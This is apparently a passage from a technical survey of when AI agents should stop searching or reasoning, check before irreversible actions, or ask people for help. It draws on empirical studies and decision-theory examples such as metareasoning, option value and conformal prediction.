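An agent that always leaves early does badly when the source recovers, and one that never leaves does badly when it doesn't.

The researchers measured the agent's judgment, belief and action separately. For judgment, they asked the agent in a copy of the conversation whether the latest result was useful or useless. For belief, they asked it in another copy how likely it was to succeed if it continued and if it answered immediately. The action was what the agent did next in the original conversation, which contained neither question.

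You can't tell from an agent's success rate why it stopped. If it answers after five useless results, it may have stopped because they were useless, or it may always answer after five results. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions at the same step. In one group of cases, the agent had judged every result so far useless. In the other, it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful, so its current run of useless results was shorter. Their contrast is the share of cases in which the agent answered in the first group, minus the share in the second. It is positive for an agent that stops because of a long useless run and zero for an agent that stops at a fixed step or at the deadline.

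Comparing decisions after long and short runs without matching them by step would be misleading, because long runs also come later. A simulated agent that always answered on its sixth action scored +0.50 on that comparison but zero on the contrast at the same step.

### Recognizing failure and searching anyway

Every agent whose judgments the researchers recorded called a failing source's results useless 97 to 100% of the time. Most of them did not call everything useless. When they first saw a paragraph that contained a needed fact, all but one of the models in this check called it useful 77 to 98% of the time. (Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time.)

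But the agents rarely acted on these judgments. The table covers questions where the source always failed and the agent judged five results in a row useless.

| Model | Questions | Answered after five useless results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |

When the researchers made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer at that point, it was right on 114 of its 284 questions. For the three small models (7 or 8 billion parameters), answering immediately succeeded 15 to 17% of the time. Their actual choices, nearly always to continue, succeeded at most 7% of the time.

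Mistaken estimates of the value of searching explain only part of this. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances if it continued, but Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favored answering, and Qwen2.5-7B at only 267 of 2,443.

All four open models in the table were slightly less likely to answer after an unbroken run of useless judgments (a negative contrast). That isn't necessarily a mistake, because an agent that has already found something useful may be right to answer. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of each further useless judgment separately from the effect of having found something useful. For the small models, one more useless judgment changed the probability of answering by only −0.02 to −0.01.

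The basic prompt didn't mention the limit of eight actions, or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so an agent could reasonably have acted as if more searching had no downside.

### Telling the agents more

The researchers then added information to the prompt. The table shows the results for two of the models, with success averaged over the six patterns. The prompts with a budget or a price also allowed the model to answer from memory.

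| Added to the basic setup | Contrast, Qwen3-8B | Success, Qwen3-8B | Contrast, Qwen3-32B | Success, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.06 | 44.8% | −0.07 | 50.9% |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.32 | 42.3% | +0.01 | 51.7% |
| Budget and countdown | −0.20 | 46.4% | 0.00 | 58.1% |
| Price for each search | −0.19 | 45.8% | +0.09 | 57.5% |
| Stopping rule in words | −0.18 | 43.9% | +0.08 | 52.6% |
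| Running count of useless results | −0.15 | 42.6% | not run | not run |
| Enforced stopping rule | +0.33 | 47.4% | +0.33 | 57.2% |

Allowing Qwen3-8B to answer from memory made it stop too early. When the source was going to recover after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result. The other two small models hardly changed their behavior.

Stating the budget made the small models answer, but on a failing source, 51 to 79% of their answers came on the final action. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions, the median answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Qwen3-8B then made 12.0 searches and lookups per question instead of 5.8, and its success rate on the failing source went from 20% to 18%.

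Each search or lookup deducted 0.05 points, and a correct answer earned 1 point. The small models still waited for the deadline, while Qwen3-32B responded partly to the evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered nearly every question regardless of the evidence and succeeded on 66% of 200 questions, compared with 52% without help and 61% under the enforced rule. Part of that lead may come from software fixes that the two earlier runs lacked, but the result shows that an agent can score well without tracking whether its source has failed.

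Showing the agent its running count ruled out the possibility that it had lost track. The three small models still didn't use the count to decide when to stop. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 19% to 36%, but because it answered early regardless of the evidence.

Reasoning had a similar effect on Qwen3-32B. With its reasoning mode on, it answered 97% of questions whose source had failed, up from 11%. But when the source was going to recover after two failures, it answered before getting any real result 47% of the time. Reasoning raised its average success over four of the patterns from 46% to 54%, but when the prompt stated the budget, reasoning lowered its success from 58% to 53%.

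In another test, agents could switch to a slower backup search that never failed. On questions where the main source had failed, Qwen3-32B had switched by the fourth action 95% of the time, Qwen3-8B 73%, and Llama-3.1-8B only 17%. By the logic of the marginal value theorem, switching early made sense here because a good alternative was close by.

### Enforcing the limit

Under the enforced rule, the harness counts the agent's useless judgments. After five in a row, it removes the search tools, so the agent can only answer. The positive contrast follows from this design, so it is not a finding. The evidence that the rule helps is that it raised average success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. When the budget was doubled, the median answer still came at the same action. The small models gained more, 13 to 20 points, when they had to decide whether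 claims were true or false. A random guess is right half the time on that task, so an agent gains more by answering at all.

Some of the benefit comes from just making the agent stop. As a control, the researchers replaced the agent's judgments with random ones that were "useless" equally often. For Qwen2.5-7B, the enforced rule gained 4.5 points over no help but only 1.1 over the random version. For Qwen3-8B, the corresponding gains were 2.6 and 2.1 points, so most of its benefit came from stopping at the right time. A simple program that marked a result useless when it shared few words with the question did about as well, so the judgments don't have to come from the model.

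Asking for a judgment after every result adds three to five model calls per question. The harness can avoid these calls by looking for phrases in the agent's reasoning that dismiss a result. This kept success within about one point of the enforced rule for Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen3 models, but it didn't work for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely states a judgment.

A limit of five failures works for sources that recover after at most three, as these did. When Zhang and colleagues used a source that recovered after exactly five, the rule cut it off just before it recovered. The success rate fell from 41% to 20% for Qwen3-8B and from 43% to 29% for Qwen3-32B.

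### A partial exception and some failed predictions

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, without any help, stopped partly because of the evidence. The researchers hadn't saved most of its judgments, so they compared sources that failed from the start with sources that failed from the third result. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the source had failed from the start. It answered 69 of 100 questions with a failed source, but it used its whole budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have taken effect. The rule raised its success on a failing source from 40% to 51%, but its average gain over the six patterns was about 2 points, which could be due to chance.

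The researchers had written down their predictions before the main runs, and several failed. They expected agents to ignore a stopping rule written in the prompt, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed it. They also expected the running count to help less than the enforced rule, yet it helped Qwen2.5-7B far more. An older model trained to search, Search-R1, answered after five useless judgments on 18% of questions, when they had predicted less than 10%. (It also called 89% of real results useless, so its judgments mean little.)

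They introduced the same-step contrast only after seeing earlier results on the same questions, so they could have chosen a measure that fitted those results. They therefore tested it again on 300 new questions, and all nineteen predictions held.

The main limitation is that the failures were artificial. An unrelated paragraph is easy to recognize, while a real source may return something partial or out of date. When the paragraphs were on the right topic but lacked the answer, the open models called them useless only 76 to 97% of the time, and answered after five such judgments on 5 to 21% of questions. The Claude models went through fewer of the tests. Answering from memory is also risky, because what a model remembers may be wrong or outdated.

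### Searching when it cannot help

A search can also fail to help because the model already knows the answer, or because no answer exists. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Access to search raised the models' average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. But the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

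Most of the benefit came from the first few searches. The older model o4-mini had an overall accuracy of 57.4% without search, 59.9% with at most one search and 60.9% with at most three. With up to 19 searches, its accuracy was 60.1%, and it used nearly twice as much computation per correct response as with a limit of three.

Xie and colleagues also worked out how many searches the models could have skipped. On questions that six models got right, they made an average of 0.62 searches when 0.36 would have been enough. That is about 70% more than needed, or about one unnecessary search for every four questions. The figure also relies on hindsight, and some of these searches were probably sensible checks, like some of the coding agents' extra steps after their first correct patch.

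Poor results seemed to make models search more. With a noisy collection of web pages in place of Wikipedia, the models used 3.6 times as much computation per correct response. This measure includes the text that the model reads, so longer pages could explain part of the increase. Switching to another source won't help if the question has no answer. The agent has to recognize this from the results, but only 13 to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. When all the retrieved documents did, the models declined to answer about 90% of the time or more.

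### Research agents that repeat themselves

On longer tasks, an agent can exhaust a useful source by repeatedly asking it the same things. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) followed seven research agents for up to 100 steps. At each step, they measured how many of the relevant documents an agent had found and, on one of the three question sets, whether it could already answer correctly. Most agents came close to their final accuracy within several steps and then continued with little benefit, though two kept improving gradually. As the runs went on, the agents retrieved more and more documents they had already seen.

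The researchers added a controller, a separate model that tracks signs of progress such as the share of retrieved documents that are new. After each search, the controller lets the agent continue, gives it a substantially different query or makes it answer. These are the results for four of the agents on 830 difficult questions.

| Agent | Searches, alone | Searches, with controller | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, with controller |
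|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DR | 77.8 | 33.6 | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| WebWeaver | 75.0 | 50.7 | 47.8% | 51.3% |
| CPM-Explore | 29.6 | 21.7 | 30.5% | 29.7% |
| CPM-Report | 14.4 | 18.2 | 11.7% | 12.0% |

Across all seven, the controller saved an average of 14 searches and raised accuracy by about 3 points. CPM-Report had been stopping too early, and with more searches it found 31% of the relevant documents instead of 19%.

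Some of these gains may come from using a stronger model rather than from better stopping. The controller and its suggested queries came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is probably stronger than the small models behind several of the agents. However, WebWeaver also runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and still gained 3.5 points.

When a long run of searches finds nothing useful, changing the query can help more than stopping or abandoning the source. In one run, Tongyi-DR spent 89 steps on similar searches about actresses prosecuted over a play and found none of the relevant documents. With the controller, it soon searched for events under the Greek military junta instead and found the right answer in 13 steps.

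The controller also sometimes let a search run too long or ended it too soon. In one case, it let an agent search about 30 more steps for a fact that wasn't in the collection. In another, the agent had found the film it was looking for and was running a last check. That check returned nothing new, so the controller told the agent to stop, and the agent's final answer never named the film.

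## Deciding when to stop thinking

An agent that has stopped using a failing source can still reason about what it already knows. Suppose a coding agent has read two functions, one that returns a time in seconds and one that expects milliseconds. It has all the information it needs to explain the bug, but it won't do so until it connects the two facts. Connecting them may change which patch it submits, even though it has observed nothing new.

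### The value of a computation

In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how an agent should decide whether such thinking is worthwhile, a problem known as metareasoning. They defined the value of a computation as the expected gain from changing the chosen action, minus the cost of the time the computation takes:

$$\mathrm{VOC} = \mathbb{E}\big[U(a') - U(a)\big] - C(t).$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent would take now, $a'$ is the one it would choose after the computation, $U$ is the value of an action, and $C(t)$ is the loss from waiting for time $t$. This quantity is the value of information, applied to a computation instead of an observation. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) notes that a computation's value also depends on the later computations it enables. So a computation that changes nothing by itself can still be worth doing, as is true of observations.

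An agent can be very uncertain about which option is better and still have little reason to keep thinking. Suppose it must choose between two patches that are equally likely to be the better one, and the better one is worth only 0.2 points more. Thinking that always identified the better patch would change the agent's choice half the time and gain 0.2 points when it did, for an average gain of 0.1 points.

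Now suppose the agent is 90% sure that patch A is better by 2 points, with a 10% chance that patch B is better by 10. Without more thinking, it would choose A, which is ahead by 0.8 points on average. Thinking that always identified the better patch would gain 10 points 10% of the time, an average of 1 point. If thinking lowers the score by 0.3 points, the agent should do it in this case even though it is already 90% sure, but not in the first case, where it has no idea which patch is better.

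The first agent can stop because it knows the patches are close in value. If its estimates for the two patches were equal but either might be better by 10 points, finding out which was better would be worth 5 points on average.

### Anytime algorithms

Working out the value of every thought would itself take a lot of thinking. Designers can avoid this with an anytime algorithm, a procedure that has a usable answer ready whenever someone interrupts it and improves that answer as it runs. They measure how good its answers are after different running times. The algorithm should stop when running longer would improve the answer too little to justify the extra time.

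Suppose a program plans a delivery route, and after $t$ minutes its plan saves $40(1 - e^{-t/5})$ minutes of driving. The savings grow by 8 minutes per minute of planning at first, and more slowly after that. If one van is waiting for the plan, the program should stop when that rate falls to 1, after 10.4 minutes. The plan then saves 35 minutes, for a net gain of 24.6 minutes. Planning for 20 minutes would save 39 minutes but leave a net gain of only 19. If three vans were waiting and the total savings were the same, the program should stop after 4.9 minutes.

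This works when the curve flattens steadily. A program searching for a proof may make no visible progress until it succeeds, so a flat stretch is no reason to stop. The curve is also an average over many problems, and an agent that can track its progress on the current one may do better than the average suggests. For reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, the curve can even fall. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes earlier work in which accuracy rose and then fell as the reasoning got longer, because each added step was another chance to make a mistake.

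### Deciding from one sample

People often make judgments as if they had considered only one or two possibilities. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked whether this could be a good strategy. Suppose a driver is choosing between a bridge and a tunnel. The driver imagines one way the traffic might be and notes which route would be faster. The more probable a traffic condition is, the more likely the driver is to imagine it. After one or more such samples, the driver takes the route that was faster most often.

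Suppose the driver believes the better route has somewhere between a 50% and a 100% chance of being faster, with every value in that range equally likely. A driver who guesses is right 50% of the time. One sample raises this to 67%, three samples to 70% and five to 71%. Perfect use of the same beliefs would reach only 75%, so the first sample provides two-thirds of the possible gain. More samples are useless when the routes are about equally likely to be faster, because even the best choice is then right only about half the time. They also help little when one route is almost always faster, because the first sample usually shows which. They help most when the better route has around a 70% chance of being faster.

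Each sample also delays the next decision. Suppose a right choice earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, acting takes five seconds and each sample takes one second. With one sample per decision, the agent earns about 3.3 points a minute. With three, it chooses correctly more often but makes fewer decisions, so it earns only 3.0. According to Vul and colleagues, one sample is best as long as acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. Wald's test, which takes more samples only when the evidence is close, needs about as few samples on average.

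The argument requires a long series of decisions, so that the agent can use the time it saves on one for the next, and doesn't apply to an agent with a single important decision to make. It also assumes that the samples come from sound beliefs, since an agent with mistaken beliefs will sample mistaken possibilities. Finally, showing that deciding from one sample can be optimal doesn't prove that people do it for this reason.

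### Giving a reasoning model a token budget

Reasoning models have made stopping a practical question, because users pay for every token (a word or part of a word) the model writes while thinking. The simplest control is a budget. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models take an effort setting from none to max, and Google's Gemini takes a thinking level.

A strict budget depends only on the number of tokens used so far, which is trivial to check. Its weakness is that problems differ in how much thinking they need, and the question alone gives limited evidence of how much, as *MetaCtrl* (2026) points out. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) estimated what a perfect choice of budget could achieve by using the answer key to find the smallest of twelve budgets that led to a correct answer for each question. On math and science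 questions, choosing budgets this way raised the accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-20b from 82% with full reasoning to 89%, with fewer tokens. But twelve attempts also give the model twelve chances to be right by luck, so no real stopping rule could achieve all of that gain.

When several problems share a budget, thinking about one leaves less for the others. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 math problems, with a point value on each problem and one token budget for the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the problems in the order given and spent less on later ones. With 20 problems, the tokens spent on a problem had a correlation of −0.48 with its position and +0.11 with its point value. DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work on 4.5 problems out of 10, but on only 4.7 out of 20. When asked to plan, the models spread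 their effort more evenly but still didn't favor the problems worth the most.

### Stopping on agreement, confidence or internal signals

Other methods check for signs that the model is ready to answer. Most research on these methods uses open models because the software has to interrupt the reasoning. It inserts a marker that ends the thinking, and the model answers from what it has written so far.

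Agreement between answers is the easiest sign to interpret. A system can run the model several times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, found this a better use of computation than a larger thinking budget. The first few runs help most. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the older model DeepSeek-R1 got 74% on a competition math test with one run, 79% with four and 80% with sixteen. To use less computation, a system can instead prompt the model for a provisional answer at several points in one run and stop when the answer no longer changes. Each check still requires a full answer, which may take thousands of tokens for a programming task. Agreement can also mislead when the model keeps making the same mistake.

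A model's confidence is easier to check. The model starts a provisional answer, and the software reads the probability it assigned to the first few tokens. This works when the answer is a number or a letter, but the first 20 tokens of a program are usually imports and a function name, so high confidence in them doesn't show that the program works. An overconfident model will also stop too soon.

A probe uses the model's internal state (the numbers the model computes as it writes) to predict whether the model can stop thinking. This uses almost no extra tokens, but the probe needs training on many examples of reasoning cut off at different points, and it may not work on other models or tasks. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) argues that models contain a usable signal for when to stop, but that the standard way of generating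 text hides it.

Nguyen and colleagues compared ten methods on five models. They recorded each model's full reasoning and replayed it to see where each method would have stopped. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the models.

| Method and signal | Math and science, gpt-oss-20b | Math and science, Qwen3.5-4B | Factual questions, gpt-oss-20b | Factual questions, Qwen3.5-4B |
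|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 82.4 | 80.2 | 61.1 | 56.9 |
| Answer Convergence (agreement) | 74.1 | 65.6 | 60.9 | 53.3 |
| DEER (confidence) | 77.3 | 68.6 | 59.4 | 46.5 |
| CoDE-Stop (changes in confidence) | 60.1 | 53.2 | 59.3 | 45.5 |
| Thought Calibration (probe) | 66.1 | 30.8 | 60.2 | 49.2 |
| No reasoning | 38.1 | 46.9 | 53.6 | 52.4 |

Most of these methods lost a lot of accuracy on math and science, usually because they stopped too early. Three of them made Qwen3.5-4B worse on factual questions than it was without reasoning. Statistical Early Exit, which is not in the table, kept nearly all the accuracy but saved few tokens. These results are much less favorable than some developers' own. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Razaviyayn and Feizi, 2026) reports that CoDE-Stop saves 25 to 50% of tokens with a better trade-off than earlier methods.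 A likely reason is that a threshold that suits one model and task doesn't suit others.

Stopping late can also do harm because a model may abandon a correct answer, as *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) also describes. Once gpt-oss-20b had reached a correct answer, later attempts on the same question were wrong less than 4% of the time on the three math tests and 13% of the time on graduate-level science. Some of these errors reflect random variation between attempts. Nguyen and colleagues stopped models at random points and found that accuracy fell between an earlier and a later point by only about 1.2 percentage points more than this variation would explain. The main reason to stop these models is therefore to save compute, not to prevent them from abandoning correct answers.

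Forcing a model to stop thinking doesn't always end its reasoning. Judging by words such as "wait", Qwen3.5-4B seemed to continue reasoning inside its answer in nearly half of early stops, while gpt-oss-20b almost never did. Some of the reasoning apparently saved by stopping early may therefore just move into the answer.

### Confidence is not the value of continuing

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence threshold can be the wrong rule for when to stop. In *OS-Pruner*, Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) treat each step of reasoning as a choice between answering now and using more compute for another step, as in the recursive equation for observations. They prove that the best fixed threshold can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best stopping policy's reward.

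Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right if it answers now, and a correct answer is worth 1 point. Half the time, it is one short calculation away from the solution, and finishing deducts 0.1 points. The other half, it is using an approach that won't work, and following it to the end deducts 1 point. The best policy finishes the calculation in the first situation and answers immediately in the second, earning 0.5 points on average. A confidence threshold leads to the same choice in both situations because the confidence is the same. The model then averages 0.1 points if it always stops and slightly less than 0 if it always continues.

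Ehab and colleagues trained a small addition to the model to make this choice. The reward was the answer's accuracy minus a penalty for each token. The table gives averages over three math tests.

| Method | Accuracy, DeepSeek 7B | Tokens saved | Accuracy, gpt-oss-20b | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 71.4% | none | 84.4% | none |
| Probe with a fixed threshold | 70.8% | 11% | 83.9% | 2% |
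| Predictor of answer agreement | 70.2% | 13% | 83.2% | 6% |
| Separate checking model | 69.8% | 23% | 82.9% | 12% |
| Trained stopping policy | 71.1% | 24% | 82.7% | 11% |

The trained policy was clearly the best for the DeepSeek model, an older one that writes long chains of reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b, which is already more concise, it did no better than the separate checking model. With the DeepSeek model, the policy cut 59% of the tokens on grade-school problems but only 7% on olympiad-style ones, where more of the thinking was useful. Preparing the training data for each model took one to four days on four graphics processors. Ehab and colleagues tested the policy only on math.

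### Abandoning a promising line too soon

In *MetaCtrl*, underthinking means stopping while more computation would still be worthwhile. Wang and colleagues use the word for a different mistake, dropping a promising approach to try another. A model that does this can still write a very long answer. In their tests, older reasoning models used 225% more tokens and changed approach far more often in wrong answers than in correct ones.

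This comparison doesn't prove that the changes caused the mistakes, since hard problems lead to both. Wang and colleagues therefore had two other models judge whether each abandoned approach could have led to the correct answer. The judges found at least one such approach in over 70% of wrong answers. That figure is weak evidence, because the judges were told the correct answer and misjudged about 18% of wrong approaches in a check. If those errors were independent, the judges would have an 87% chance of accepting at least one of ten wrong approaches.

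Their intervention is more convincing. They made words such as "alternatively" less likely during the first 600 tokens of each approach, which made the model pursue each one for longer. QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on 30 competition problems rose from 38% to 44%, though DeepSeek-R1's rose by only one point. Prompting DeepSeek-R1 to finish every idea didn't help.

Discouraging every change of approach also makes a model stick with bad approaches. In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to discourage only unnecessary changes. At each point where a model had switched, they made it continue with its previous approach instead. If that led to the correct answer, they trained the model to be more likely to continue there. Across four models, this saved 19 to 35% of tokens on average and raised accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points. It also helped on programming problems, although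 they trained the models only on math problems. Committing to an approach sooner can therefore save tokens and improve accuracy, whereas cutting off reasoning usually saves tokens but lowers accuracy.

### Simulating instead of testing

An agent with tools can also overthink by predicting how its environment would respond when it could act and find out. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this in about 3,900 records of agents trying to fix software bugs on SWE-bench Verified. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each record for overthinking from 0 to 10, without telling it whether the fix had worked. The score was based on three patterns: long planning with little action, several actions at once without waiting for the results, and quitting without checking. Four experts scored 20 of the records, and their scores agreed well with Claude's.

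Models with higher average scores fixed fewer bugs. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 percentage points lower among other models. Reasoning models also had higher scores on average, 3.5 compared with 2.2 for other models.

The design doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures. Smaller models had higher overthinking scores, but they may fail more for other reasons. The score also measures more than thinking, since an agent that quits before it has made a fix gets a high score. That agent also fails, so some of the correlation is built in. An agent that tries the same broken fix over and over scores zero, because it waits for feedback each time.

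The closest thing to an experiment on the amount of thinking had the opposite result. When Cuadron and colleagues made OpenAI's o1 think more by raising its effort setting, it fixed 29% of the bugs instead of 21%, and its average score on their measure of overthinking fell slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4.

The score still helped predict which attempt succeeded, perhaps because it helps identify agents that quit early. Running o1 twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower score fixed 27% of the bugs for $800, compared with 29% for $1,400 at high effort. Letting o1 call tools through a built-in interface raised its success rate to 48% and lowered its score to 1.05, but a better interface could improve both without one causing the other.

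### What newer agents do

Many newer agents alternate between thinking and acting. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model that reasons before each tool call and again after seeing the result, with its earlier reasoning still in its context. It can therefore revise its plan after every observation, unlike a model that does all its thinking at the start. *ProAct* (2026) trains agents on examples of planning ahead, taken from a search in the real environment, to address the gap between imagined and real results.

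The timing of the reasoning seems to matter more than keeping a record of it. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave two small Qwen models tasks in which locks limited their actions and could change state. Reasoning written just before each action accounted for most of the drop in forbidden commands. Agents that had only an old note hardly responded to a later event that made the note wrong.

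When the newer coding agents that Cim and colleagues recorded worked too long, they were mostly testing and reviewing their patches, so simulating instead of testing was not their main problem. But Mia and Amini (2026), in *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, found that agents also misjudged how much to reason. Some runs used extra reasoning that raised costs without a matching gain in accuracy, and others used too little and ended in wrong or incomplete answers.

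Frontier models may also leave useful computation undone. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tested three of them with an added, explicit process for deciding what work is worth doing next. The models did better with this process in every matched comparison on four benchmarks at the main budget settings. They also used more of their budget and kept improving at larger budgets, where without it they often stopped improving.

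## Irreversible actions, and when to ask or decline

Two agents with the same beliefs and the same available check can be right to act differently if only one could undo a mistake. Suppose each is 95% sure that its next action is right. A right action gains 10 points, and a perfect check subtracts 1. One agent is about to rename some files, and a mistake would lose 5 points. The other is about to delete a database that may be the only copy, and a mistake would lose 100.

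| | A mistake loses 5 | A mistake loses 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 |
| Check first | 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 | 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 |

Checking first is worth the same to both, because an agent that finds a mistake drops the action and loses only the price of the check. So the first agent should act and the second should check. More generally, an agent with probability $p$ of being right should check before acting when

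$$(1-p)\,L > c,$$

where $L$ is the loss from a mistake and $c$ the cost of the check. With a loss of 5, it should act without checking only if it is at least 80% sure. With a loss of 100, it has to be 99% sure. (Below 10%, the action is so unlikely to be right that even the check isn't worth its cost, and the agent should drop the idea.)

A check can be justified even when the agent isn't sure that a mistake would be permanent. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that no backup exists, and that a mistake would lose 100 points without a backup but only 5 with one. The expected loss from a mistake is then 24 points. If the agent is 95% confident that its action is right, any expected loss above 20 points justifies the check.

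### Option value

Irreversibility makes mistakes worse, and it also prevents the agent from using what it learns later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyzes the second effect for a decision about whether to develop wild land.

Suppose a government can develop a valley now or decide next year. Development earns 1 point in the first year and 5 points after that. An undeveloped valley earns nothing in the first year. After that, it has a 40% chance of being worth 10 points, perhaps because a rare species turns out to live there, and is otherwise worth nothing. Developing now is worth 6 points, developing next year 5, and never developing 4 on average. A government that compares these three plans will develop now.

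But if the government will know by next year what the valley is worth, a fourth plan is to wait and then choose. Waiting is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 points, so the government should wait. This result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the calculation uses only averages. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in 1974 and called it the irreversibility effect.

Economists use "option value" for two different quantities. The first is quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Here it is 2 points, because learning raises the value of waiting from 5 points to 7. The second is the net advantage of waiting, which is 1 point after subtracting the 1 point of first-year earnings that waiting gives up. Traeger (2014) shows in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that this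 net advantage corresponds to the option value used in the theory of investment.

The argument for waiting depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If the government could restore the valley for free, it should develop now and restore later if necessary, a plan worth 8 points. If it would know no more next year than it does now, waiting would lose it a point. Likewise, an agent gains nothing by postponing a deletion if it has no prospect of finding out more.

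Waiting can also close options. If the only developer has a probability $q$ of going elsewhere during the year, the wait-and-choose plan is worth $7 - 3q$ points, and the government should develop now if $q$ is above one-third. In environmental policy, both acting and waiting are often partly irreversible. A government can't recover money spent on equipment that has only one purpose, as the OECD notes, but an ecosystem may collapse permanently while the government waits to buy it.

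The same can happen to a software agent that finds a working password in a public file. While it waits for the owner to reply, anyone can copy the password and use it. Disabling the password causes some inconvenience, but the owner can issue a new one in a minute. If the agent has permission to disable passwords, acting keeps more options open than waiting.

### Asking as an observation

A question to a person is an observation like any other. It takes up the person's time, the answer may come late, and it may be wrong. Suppose the agent with the database asks its user to approve the deletion, which costs 1 point of the user's time. The user reads the request quickly, approves a fifth of wrong actions, and rejects one right action in twenty. Asking is then worth

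$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 0.2 \times 100 - 1 \approx 7.0,$$

which is less than the 8.5 from a perfect check but still much better than the 4.5 from acting at once. If the reply takes a day and the delay halves the gain from a right action, asking is worth only 2.5, and the agent does better to act. Frequent questions may also make the answers less reliable, since someone who approves fifty requests an hour probably reads each one less carefully.

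Dong and colleagues, whose agents weighed questions against the burden on the user, illustrate how stakes should affect the number of questions. In both of two guessing games, the agent lost 0.05 points for each question. Naming the right animal earned 1 point, and diagnosing the right illness earned 10. In one medical game, the agent was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions. Stopping at 90% confidence would have given the wrong diagnosis. The agent estimated that another question was still worth 0.70 points, so it continued, and after 13 questions it correctly diagnosed constipation. In one animal game, it stopped after eight questions with the right animal, although it was only 55% confident. Waiting for 90% confidence would have taken 17 questions and led to the same answer.

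The method's results are less clear-cut than these two games suggest. Across all the animal games, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 11.5 questions with the method and 8.5 with the 90% rule, though it was also right more often with the method. When Dong and colleagues raised the penalty for each question to 0.20 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged −0.96 points with the method, whereas it would have scored about zero by never asking.

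### Deciding when to ask, with a guarantee

An agent needs trustworthy probabilities to calculate what a question is worth. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that works without them. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In their example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

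1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, labeled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses among the letters, and the software reads the probability it gives to each.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose from those that remain.

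The threshold comes from earlier examples. Suppose the designers have 99 scenarios, each labeled with the right option, and want step 3 to keep the right option at least 85% of the time. They rank the scenarios by the probability the model gave to the right option and use the 85th highest as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, step 3 keeps both and the robot asks. If the model gives them 0.90 and 0.06, step 3 keeps only the plastic bowl and the robot picks it up.

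Writing $C(x)$ for the options that survive in scenario $x$, $y$ for the right option and $\epsilon$ for the permitted error rate, the guarantee is

$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

The guarantee holds because a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With the new one there are 100 scenarios, so the chance that it ranks among the top 85 is 85%. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate for this to work. A poor model leaves more options above the threshold, so the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen test, the robot's planner asked for help in 67% of scenarios with PaLM-2L, a Google model of the time, and in 86% with GPT-3.5, which tended to favor the letters D and E. The planner reached the target of 85% correct plans with both models.

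The argument fails for a task with several steps, because what the robot sees at one step depends on what it did before. Ren and colleagues therefore treat each whole task as a single example and rank it by the lowest probability the right option received at any step.

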